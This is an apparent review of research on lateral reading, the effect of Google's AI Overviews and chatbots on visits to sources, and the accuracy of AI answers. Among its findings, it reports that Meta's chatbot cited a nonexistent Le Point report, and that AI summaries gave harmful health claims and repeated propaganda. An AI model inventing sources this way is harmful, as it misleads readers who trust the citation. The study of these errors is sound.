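- **Two pages about gun control.** Students chose between a Wikipedia entry and a page with the text of a National Rifle Association brochure as a starting point for research. When researchers later gave ninth-graders a multiple-choice task of this kind, only 6% chose the right answer before any lessons. Guessing among the four answers would have produced about 25%.

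A score that far below chance means pupils were following rules that led them to wrong answers. Two of the most common were that Wikipedia is never a good source and that a university web address always is. Teachers may have encouraged some pupils to think this way. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* describes the CRAAP test, a popular checklist on a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, as encouraging close reading of the page itself. The Stanford researchers complained in Stanford News (2019) that focusing students' attention on a single site can mislead them.

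Scores in the national study varied with school year, grades, family background and race, but no demographic group did well. Students also showed little sign of improvement since 2016. So a finding in 2026 that teenagers can't investigate a website is not, by itself, evidence that AI has harmed them.

### What a few hours of teaching changed

The same group then asked whether students could learn the fact checkers' method. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course at a large state university. Students watched videos, evaluated sources about food, and then watched a researcher check the same sources. The tests before and after the modules covered social and political topics, to see whether students could apply the method to unfamiliar subjects.

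Among the 87 students who finished, the average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. On the task about a climate website, 3 students read laterally before the course and 67 did afterwards. The number who treated a ".org" address as a sign of reliability fell from 23 to 7.

Opening another page was easier to teach than drawing the right conclusion from it. Of the 67 students who left the site, 36 raised sound doubts about it, while the other 31 decided it was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. The share of the class that read laterally rose from 3% to 77%, and the share that also reached a sound judgement rose from 2% to 41%. The study had no comparison group, but the rest of a nutrition course seems unlikely to explain why so many students looked up who funds a climate website.

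In a trial in a large Midwestern school district, teachers trained by the researchers taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. According to the abstract on beSpacific, the 271 students in those classes improved significantly more than 228 matched students in ordinary classes. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Curriculum Evaluation* describes the gains in an earlier California pilot as "modest but promising" and says the group revised the lessons before the larger trial. Google's charitable arm supported the curriculum.

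*Measuring what matters* describes in more detail what pupils still got wrong. One ninth-grade biology teacher taught her or his classes five hour-long lessons during the 2021–22 school year. Pupils attempted lateral reading in 7% of answers before the lessons and 61% after. Some looked up a climate website, found that it took money from companies like Exxon Mobil, and counted that in its favour. Others were impressed that engineers worked there, or opened Wikipedia and missed the relevant sentence. On the multiple-choice task, correct answers rose from 6% to 59%, but a third of pupils still chose an answer that treated university pages as always reliable.

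SERC's training slides for teachers, *Preparing to Support Students' Lateral Reading*, help explain these failures by breaking the skill into parts. A pupil has to choose good search terms, find a credible second source, understand what she reads, locate the passage that bears on the first source, and know whether it should raise or lower her trust. The pupils who admired Exxon's money had managed most of this but didn't know why an oil company might pay for a website on climate change, which an hour-long lesson on using browser tabs won't teach them.

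Most of these tests measure whether students can identify who is behind a website, not whether they can verify a claim. In *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (*American Educational Research Journal*), McGrew and Reynolds (2026) examined how students talked through their research during lessons that presented both skills as lateral reading. They concluded that judging a source and verifying a claim involve different reasoning and should be taught separately. A student who has learned to look up a website's funding may still not know what to do when two respectable pages disagree.

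There is less evidence on teaching people to weigh sources against each other. In a classroom trial by McGrew, reported in Maryland Today, students assessed claims about historical figures, such as whether the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez opposed Mexican immigration. Before the lessons, 25% gave a relevant explanation of why they could trust a source they had used. Afterwards, 71% did. That is a large gain, but explaining one source well falls short of comparing several.

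These trials don't show how long the gains last. The nutrition students took their final test as part of a five-week course, so we don't know whether they were still opening second tabs to check sources a year later. In her 2024 review of such lessons, McGrew found signs of improvement in learners from primary school to adulthood, but called for much more research on how long teaching should run and what training teachers need.

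Some students seem to improve without special lessons. *An exploratory analysis of how civic online reasoning develops during college*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, followed students at a large public university across three years. At the start, 70% performed at the lowest level, and scores rose over time. Social science students did better than those in science and engineering, which suggests that what people study matters. The later years of the study may overlap with the spread of chatbots, so the study is a less reliable baseline than the earlier tests.

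### When searching makes people more wrong

Advice on misinformation is often simply to look things up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested that advice in five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021. They sent Americans popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether the central claim was true. They treated professional fact checkers' most common verdict on each article as the right answer.

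In the first and fifth experiments, one group was told to search online before judging an article and another group was not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who called an article true.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
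| 2. Same people twice, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same people twice, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people twice, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, this meant that the share of people who believed a false article rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to "false".

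Searching made people more inclined to believe both true and false articles, so whether it helps depends on what they look up. If true and false articles came up equally often, searching would have done slightly more good than harm in the first and fifth experiments, and more harm than good in the rest. Most news that people read is true, which makes the net effect more favorable. But people probably don't search for a random sample of what they read, and someone who looks up mainly dubious stories would benefit less and be misled more often.

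Aslett and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from "data voids", subjects or phrases for which a search engine has little reliable material. Low-quality sites copy one another's stories and use distinctive wording. Mainstream outlets often don't cover the same story, and fact checks arrive late or not at all. A person who searches using the story's wording then finds several sites that seem to confirm it.

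In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results through a browser extension. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable news site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned none. Across all the false articles, about 9% of searches were the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search by headline or address.

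People whose search results included a fair share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who had not searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe false articles as people who had not searched. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiments because the search terms people chose helped determine which results they saw.

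Wineburg and McGrew had watched something similar happen to one of the historians in their study. She had the right idea, which was to investigate minimumwage.com by searching for its name, but she didn't know how to search. She put a space in the middle of the name and left out quotation marks, and the results all came from the organisation she was trying to check. She added "conservative?", got another useless page, and went back to reading the original site.

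There are reasons to be cautious about the backfire result. The fact checkers often disagreed, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict would not have changed if one fact checker had voted differently, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies on their main measure. In contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that after people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average credibility rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Those viewers were doubtful to begin with and may have searched for reasons to stay doubtful.

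Aslett and colleagues also distinguish just advising people to search from courses such as Civic Online Reasoning, which teach them how. Their result is a warning about searching without skill. It also weakens one assumption behind the fear of erosion, that people learn to compare sources well by using search engines. If they did, years of practice should have made them better at it. A reader who would otherwise paste a headline into a search engine and glance at the results may lose very little by reading an AI summary instead.

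### Who had a skill to lose

A small number of people could compare sources very well, though nobody has counted them. They included the professional fact checkers and a minority of the historians. Wineburg and McGrew also suggest studying librarians and experienced Wikipedia editors. Many of those who have the skill use it every day and could lose their jobs over a mistake, so they have good reasons to maintain it.

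Most American teenagers had almost no skill at investigating a deceptive website, so they had little of it to lose. College students who had not had lessons did nearly as poorly. There is little evidence about adults in general. The search experiments tested what happened when people looked up news stories, but not how well people compare good sources once they have found them.

The people in between, who can check a claim when something prompts them but don't do it by habit, probably have the most to lose from disuse. They include the Stanford students who found Berman only after the prompt, and students who have just had a few hours of lessons. A nutrition student who has just learned to open a second tab has a few weeks of practice, compared with a fact checker's years.

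Young people are more at risk of never learning to compare sources than of losing the skill. Very few students had learned lateral reading just by using search engines, so AI summaries threaten their learning mainly if they replace lessons in it or the practice students need afterwards.

The tests also overlooked the more basic skill of telling reputable publishers from unreliable ones. They mostly used hard cases, such as front groups, disguised advertisements and footage with a false caption. Wineburg and McGrew mention in passing that their historians and students easily told the *New York Times* from the *National Enquirer*. Much everyday checking, such as choosing a hospital's page over a parenting blog, needs little more than that. This skill is probably far more common than lateral reading, but it works only when people can see who published what.

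## Whether AI summaries reduce visits to sources

Most Google searches now end without a visit to another website. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an estimate of up to 68% for American searches in the first four months of 2026. Google's older instant answers also end searches, and many of the questions that trigger an AI Overview never needed a visit, so AI summaries explain only part of that figure. Researchers have to compare similar searches with and without the summaries to measure their effect.

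### An experiment that hid the summaries

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The 1,065 people who qualified installed a browser extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks.

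Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned 396 participants to see Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview as it appeared and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure if there was one, so they are unlikely to have clicked more just to please the researchers.

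The first two groups made 70,132 searches. Google produced an Overview for about 42% of them, including the ones the extension hid.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
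| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

When Google produced an Overview for a search, showing it cut clicks by 38% and made users a third more likely to click nothing. The differences on other searches were small and could easily be due to chance, as expected, since the study's browser extension didn't change those pages. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a revised version of the paper presented at a seminar in July, reports 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without a click.

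Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. People clicked 0.32 times per search with the Overview there and 0.60 times without it. Hiding Overviews that were lower down made no difference. That may be because people scroll past them less often, but Google chose the positions and may put Overviews lower for questions where people want a website anyway.

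These are large proportions of a small number of visits. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw Overviews made about 16 clicks on the affected searches, while those who didn't made seven or eight more, or roughly one extra page every two days. Across all searches, including those that never triggered an Overview, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about 19%. That average loss is likely to grow as Overviews spread. The share of American searches with an Overview rose from 15% to 43% in a year, according to Similarweb data cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026).

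People didn't seem to miss the summaries. In a closing survey, both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews reduce visits to publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The ease rating is the most relevant to source comparison, because people without summaries opened more pages but found searching no harder. The survey measured only impressions, so it can't show whether either group came away with more accurate beliefs.

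Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned in their preregistration of *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* to recruit about 1,500 people. They ended up with fewer, but had calculated that about 125 in each group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The April paper also omits the planned breakdown by type of question, which matters more because the published averages mix quick lookups with questions where checking a second source is worthwhile.

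### From clicks to comparisons

A reader who would have opened only one page loses no practice at comparing sources when a summary replaces that visit. The published figures don't show how many searches led to two or more pages, but they do limit how high that number could be.

For every 100 searches that trigger an Overview, people make 61 clicks when the Overview is hidden and 38 when it is shown. If every click were one of two from the same search, at most about 30 searches could have led to two pages with the Overview hidden, and at most 19 with it shown.

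The clicks can't all come in pairs, though, because the table also shows how many searches had at least one click: 46 of 100 with the Overview hidden and 28 with it shown. Each of those searches uses up one click, and a search needs at least one more to reach a second page. So the limit is

clicks − searches with at least one click,

which gives 61 − 46 = 15 searches without the Overview and 38 − 28 = 10 with it.

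Even these figures are upper limits, because one person who opened eleven pages in a single search would account for all ten extra clicks. If both groups were at their upper limits, the difference would be five searches per 100. Someone who makes 98 searches in two weeks, the average for people who saw Overviews, would lose about two chances to compare pages.

In the same figures, when people clicked, they opened about 1.4 pages per search with the Overview and 1.3 without it. So the Overview seems to reduce visits by making people less likely to leave the results page, with little effect on how many pages they open once they do. If clicks are also spread across searches in a similar way with and without the Overview, the number of searches in which people opened two or more pages fell by between a third and two-fifths.

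However, the limit misses a lot of real checking. If the parent of the child with the bumped head opens a parenting blog, then searches again for a hospital's advice and opens that, she has compared two sources, but the data record two searches with one click each. Professional fact checkers often work like this, in a series of separate searches. The data also wouldn't record a search with two clicks if a parent followed a link from the blog to the hospital, went straight to a health service's site, or noticed from the extracts on the results page that two publishers disagree.

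The count can also overstate how many independent sources someone visited. Two clicks may lead to two pages on the same shop's website, or to two sites that copied the same press release.

If people who saw Overviews were moving their comparisons into follow-up searches, they should have searched more. They made about five more searches each over the two weeks than people who didn't see Overviews, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from 22 more to 12 fewer. The extension recorded the addresses of the pages people visited, so Agarwal and Sen could count how many different publishers each person opened on one subject across several searches, but they have not yet published such a count.

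### Which visits disappear

If the lost clicks were mostly the quick "bounce" visits that Reid describes, the remaining visits should be longer on average. Agarwal and Sen later reported in ProMarket that the groups did not differ in how long people stayed on a page or how often they quickly went back. This is fairly strong evidence against Reid's account, at least for desktop users. It suggests that Overviews remove ordinary visits of all lengths, including some in which people would have read properly.

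Where the Overview was at the top of the page, clicks on the first result fell the most, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, but that was less than half of the total loss. People also made fewer visits to results further down, which they could have reached only by passing over the first one. The losses therefore did not come almost entirely from people who used to click the top result and stop, as those who think there was little skill to erode might expect. Choosing a lower result is weak evidence of judgement, but it means that someone looked at more than one publisher's name.

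Wikipedia has also lost readers, which matters because fact checkers often use it for initial background. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The estimate comes from comparing English articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers presumably weren't seeing Overviews. Something else could have affected English Wikipedia at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, although the size of the drop is plausible.

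Google disputes reports of dramatic falls in traffic. Reid wrote in 2025 that they often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that began before AI features arrived. A randomised experiment largely avoids those problems. Reid also argued that Overviews lead people to search more and ask longer questions, which is harder to test in two weeks. People who are used to asking Google complicated questions may keep doing so after an extension hides the Overviews. If summaries have encouraged people to look up things they used to leave unchecked, the experiment would miss those extra searches and any resulting visits.

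### Do people open the cited pages?

The easiest way to check a summary is to open one of the pages it cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew Research Center researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined how often people do this. They used browsing records from a panel of 900 American adults chosen to be as representative as possible. In March 2025 the panel made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of the searches produced an Overview.

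People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one. These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the search and each person's usual habits. The researchers warn that they can't tell from their data whether Overviews caused the differences, since people may have different needs when they make the searches that produce Overviews.

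The figures probably understate clicking. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, and matched clicks to at most three cited links. They also recorded only the next page a person visited, so they missed readers who opened an ordinary result first and then came back to click a cited source. The experiment with the extension suggests a somewhat higher figure. In the same ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks on pages with an Overview, that is about three clicks per 100 such searches.

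Either way, at least 95% of the time, people who see an Overview don't open the sources it cites. Even opening one would be a weaker check than searching for the claim separately. On a phone, the sources may be hidden until the user taps to see more. The extension experiment covered only desktop computers, where the links are easier to find.

### When the answer takes over the page

The people whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode clicked even less, making 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.52 for people who saw ordinary Google, and 70% of their searches led to no click. But many more of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get back a plain list of links. Those who objected most to losing the links were probably the most likely to leave, so the average for those who stayed may be lower than it would be for everyone. On the other hand, Agarwal and Sen counted a whole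 conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which makes the clicks per search look higher. They treat the result as exploratory.

The people who stayed rated AI Mode only about 3 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality and ease. The average for everyone would probably have been lower, because the people who liked it least had already left.

A second experiment, published in August 2026 by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also suggests that Google's AI features reduce visits to outside websites. It studied 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. Removing both Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, while giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points, according to a marketer's account of the paper (Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*). The AI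 Mode group used it for a week, according to a German trade article (Dobler, 2026, *Studie*). Liu interprets both experiments as finding that Overviews cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appear, which makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke.

People who had only AI Mode told Wang and colleagues that they trusted the information less and felt less in control of their searches. They also complained about a narrower range of sources and difficulty reaching particular websites. Despite this lower trust, they visited fewer sites. Some of the checking may have moved to competing search engines, since AI Mode raised their use by 11.2 points. It isn't clear whether people went there to check answers or to get links back.

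AI Mode may also change why people visit a site. Citation Labs' *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026), a commercial study of shopping, found that people using ordinary search opened pages to discover and compare products, while those who left AI Mode mostly did so to verify a product they had already accepted. It also found that 64% of participants clicked nothing. Shopping is a poor model for checking a health claim, and Citation Labs has an interest in the subject because it studies how brands appear in AI answers. Still, if people also accept AI answers on other topics before opening a source, they may read it looking for agreement.

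### More searching at the Washington Post

The best contrary evidence comes from *The Washington Post*, which tested its AI search on readers who searched its website in October and November 2024, before launching it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 of those readers. One group saw the usual list of *Post* articles, while the other saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The table shows what readers did immediately after a search.

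| Next action | List only | AI answer and list |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article the answer cited | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

*Post* readers with AI answers opened about 19% fewer articles per search, but they made 29% more searches, so the number of articles each reader opened rose by about 5%. Unlike the people in the Pew data, they showed no sign of leaving sooner because of the answer. Many asked another question after getting an answer, whereas someone worried about disuse would have expected them to leave.

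The 14.3% is also far above the 1% that Chapekis and colleagues found on Google. Part of the gap may arise because Lee and colleagues count an article as cited if the AI answer mentioned it earlier in the session, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary list. The setting also matters, because people who search a newspaper's site have usually come to read the newspaper, and the cited article is on the site they are already using. Still, the result suggests that AI answers don't always lead to the low interest in cited links seen on Google.

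Lee and colleagues also found that individual readers with AI answers encountered a wider range of topics. Their measure, the effective number of topics, is highest when someone's reading is spread evenly over many subjects. It rose from 4.58 to 5.55, but it counts an answer as read as soon as it appears on the screen, even if the reader ignores it. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the figures were 4.58 and 4.61, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the increase came from topics mentioned in the answers.

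Wider topic coverage also differs from comparing sources. Suppose the *Post* reports that a new drug halves the risk of stroke, when the trial found a much smaller benefit. A reader who opens three *Post* articles about the drug may find the same figure in all three, because later articles often build on earlier ones and go through the same newsroom. To consult an independent source, she would have to visit another newspaper, a medical journal or a drug regulator, but the experiment recorded only what people did on the *Post*'s site. If AI answers led some readers to check a story elsewhere, or stopped others from doing so, the data would not show it.

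Lee and colleagues point out that people using Google and Perplexity might meet more topics while visiting fewer publishers. They may also ask follow-up questions within the service instead of going to a website. The extra searching at the *Post* is therefore good evidence that an AI answer can leave people curious, but it is unknown whether that curiosity would lead them to a second publisher.

### Checking a chatbot and checking a search

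Clicks are an indirect sign of checking. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) came closer to the behaviour by asking people to describe how they had looked for information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT or Google to learn about nutrition and meal planning. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day over eight working days and wrote a diary entry each day. The Google users had to add "-ai" to every search, which removes the AI Overview, so the study compares a chatbot with the older kind of search page.

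Google users described checking information against another source in 27 of 140 diary entries, or 19%. ChatGPT users did so in 3 of 98, or 3%, and the same person wrote two of the three. In another three entries, ChatGPT users said they meant to verify something but didn't describe doing it. One Google user wrote of an article, "It all looked legitimate, but I fact-checked to be sure," and described looking quickly at several other sites.

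The gap was just as wide at an earlier step, when people chose which information to use. Google users mentioned choosing information by the credibility of its source in 43 entries, for example by picking a result from the National Institutes of Health, while ChatGPT users never mentioned doing so. They filtered answers by personal preference, such as by ignoring the meat in a suggested menu. Mittal and colleagues think this is because ChatGPT had already selected the information and gave people little basis for making their own selection. ChatGPT users also began with narrow, personal questions in about a third of their entries, compared with 4% for Google users, and browsed much less, which would make them less likely to come across a second opinion by accident.

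This is suggestive evidence from a very small group. Of the 40 people assigned to each tool, only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished. Each wrote several entries, so a few conscientious people could account for much of the checking in the Google group. People may also check things without mentioning it in a diary. Mittal and colleagues say the counts indicate where behaviour differed and should not be read as measurements. Even the Google users, who were interested in the subject and had no AI summary to rely on, described checking a second source in only one in five entries.

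Larger records also show that people rarely go from a chatbot to a website. Liu cites research by Shi and colleagues in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A session can contain several questions, so the difference per question may be greater. But the comparison doesn't separate questions of fact from the many chatbot tasks that need no source, such as rewriting an email.

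### An unused habit or a lost one

Overviews reduce visits to sources on the searches where they appear, and two randomised experiments make it hard to attribute the drop to other causes. Overviews probably also reduce comparison between sources, because people who never leave the results page have fewer chances to compare them. Nobody has yet measured the fall in comparison directly, and it must be much smaller in absolute terms than the fall in clicks.

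Fewer visits could be a sign of either disuse or decay, but evidence from the first experiment favours disuse. By January 2026, many participants had probably been seeing Overviews for a year or more. Yet people were still willing to open sources when the extension hid the Overviews. They opened about 60% more pages on the affected searches, without being told to and mostly without noticing that anything had changed.

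The second clue comes from searches that never triggered an Overview. If seeing summaries had made people generally less inclined to open pages, those who kept seeing summaries should have clicked less on these searches too. They clicked 0.63 times per search and the others clicked 0.66 times, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

However, two weeks is a short time for a habit to change, and everyone in the study had used Overviews before it began. They were all adults who had learned to search when Google mainly returned links, so their habits are weak evidence about a child who has never used it that way. Checking a claim also takes more than opening a page. None of these studies had people judge unfamiliar claims without AI, so they don't show whether people became worse at deciding which pages to believe, even if they went back to opening as many as before.

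## How often AI answers are wrong and whether readers notice

Google's offer to compare sources for people works only if its summaries are accurate enough to make up for the errors that readers no longer catch. This table uses invented figures for a reader who catches 30% of errors when she uses links but only 5% when she reads a summary. The rate of errors she misses is error rate × (1 − catch rate).

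| | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers she catches | Questions on which she ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Summaries with fewer errors | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Summaries with more errors | 15% | 5% | 14.25% |

If a reader misses 95% of the errors in AI summaries and accepts a wrong answer 14% of the time when she uses links, she is better off with summaries when 10% of them are wrong and slightly worse off when 15% are. The break-even error rate is 14% ÷ 0.95, or about 14.7%.

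The formula leaves out right answers that suspicious readers reject. It also leaves out readers who decide they don't know and so believe nothing false.

### How often Google's summaries are wrong

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with known answers. Chandler (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews* that the share of summaries with the right answer rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. He estimated that a 9% error rate would mean about 616 million wrong summaries a day if half of all Google searches produced a summary. But his estimate applies the error rate for hard quiz questions to all searches, so it is a poor guide to the real number.

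Google said the test had "serious holes", according to The Decoder, objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people look up. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three points on Google's corrected version. That addresses the wrong answers but not the choice of questions.

Oumi also graded only the answer to the question asked. If a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a bump on the head, a summary could answer that correctly, add bad advice about sleep, and still count as right.

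Health answers are harder to grade because a good one includes warnings as well as facts. In the audit that produced the head-bump example, Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade Google's summaries against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. For 2,065 summaries, the criteria included at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those summaries made such a claim. One claim to avoid was that patients should have their blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days.

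The error rate for health questions in general is probably lower than 22.2%, since physicians presumably named such claims where they expected mistakes. In a more general check for factual errors, 93.4% of summaries passed. When a question described an emergency, 94.9% of summaries included advice to seek care with suitable urgency.

The summaries' main weakness was what they left out. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, and most of the accuracy points they lost were also for missing content. The physicians wrote their criteria for longer chatbot answers, which puts short summaries at a disadvantage. Still, omissions are hard for readers to catch, because someone who has never heard of a warning won't notice that it is missing.

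Neither test shows whether summaries are more accurate than ordinary search results. Oumi tested only the summaries, and Agnoli and colleagues didn't grade the search results against the physicians' criteria.

### Unsupported claims and false ones

Much larger error rates sometimes appear in discussions of AI Overviews, but many of them measure something other than wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' figure of 11%, for example, is the share of claims in Google's summaries that the cited pages did not support. Most of these claims (7.0% of all claims) were absent from the cited pages. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%.

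An unsupported claim may well be true. One summary listed AXS, a ticketing site, as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella music festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so readers couldn't tell from them whether it sells the tickets.

Some claims also failed the check because of how the researchers ran it. Xu and colleagues could not read the social media posts and videos that many summaries cited. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

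Two other results suggest that the accuracy of an AI answer is largely unrelated to whether its cited pages support it. Accuracy rose between Oumi's two rounds, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers readers could not verify through the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements, yet summaries with better support scored no higher on accuracy.

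The figure of 56.7% also looks very different from Xu and colleagues' finding that cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health. But Xu and colleagues had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used thousands of long and often complicated questions. The two teams also used different software to judge whether sources supported claims. Xu and colleagues' software was stricter than their human checkers, so they adjusted their estimate upwards.

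Support rates are therefore more useful for estimating how easily readers could catch an error than how many errors there are. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 58% of summaries contained at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support. A reader who opened every link and rejected every claim she couldn't find there would reject many true claims, but if she learned to overlook missing support, she would miss the false ones.

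### A test on propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares AI answers with links. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo displayed.

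The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot and Google's AI Overview pointed out that the question was based on a falsehood. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher "would be ecstatic" if students did this well with an ordinary search engine.

When comparing AI answers with links, NPR counted only complete failures, meaning an AI answer that never challenged the false story or a page of search results where every relevant link repeated it uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries as a group failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

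This way of counting favors links, because a results page with nine copies of a Kremlin story and one accurate report would pass, even though a reader might easily open one of the nine. In practice, then, chatbots may have a larger advantage over links than NPR's comparison suggests, and summaries may have a smaller disadvantage.

The scoring is also lenient toward answers that mention doubts only late in the text. Meta's chatbot told the researchers that a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The answer avoided a complete failure because its sixth paragraph said the chatbot couldn't find official confirmation, but a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have believed the story.

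Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The test was small and deliberately difficult, so its failure rate of a quarter is weak evidence of how often answers to everyday searches fail.

AI seems to have trouble with some of the same subjects that mislead people who use links. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Alyukov (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots can refer to Kremlin-linked sites because credible coverage is lacking, and found little sign that Russia had manipulated the models. Aslett and colleagues also use such gaps to explain why searching made people believe false news. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media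 Ecosystem*, found that 11 AI tools repeated false pro-China claims more often when asked in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%).

### What a wrong summary did to readers

Americans generally know that AI makes mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people for Google and the Ad Council's research institute. Many said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. But people may remember the few times they checked better than the many times they didn't. Experiments in which the researchers know the answer is wrong are a better test of whether people notice mistakes.

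*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) studied 261 people, who each researched one of three questions: whether antioxidants help women with fertility problems (no), whether melatonin helps with jet lag (yes), or whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps with low back pain (no). The answers in brackets come from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

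The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three search pages. The first had ordinary links. The second had links and an AI summary set up to give the wrong answer to anyone who searched for the medical question directly. The third had both of these plus a chatbot, called a copilot, that coached people in judging sources but did not answer the question.

| | Links only | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and copilot |
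|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong summary reduced the share of people who answered correctly by 23 percentage points, or about a third, compared with links alone. People who saw the wrong summary were about as confident as those who saw only links, although they were wrong more often.

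The 43.2% doesn't show how many people caught errors, because someone guessing at a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. The share of people who caught errors also seems to have varied greatly by subject. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people answered correctly about melatonin, compared with 41.7% about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. Only nine people got melatonin wrong, so even if all nine were in the groups with the misleading summary, roughly five out of six people in those groups answered correctly.

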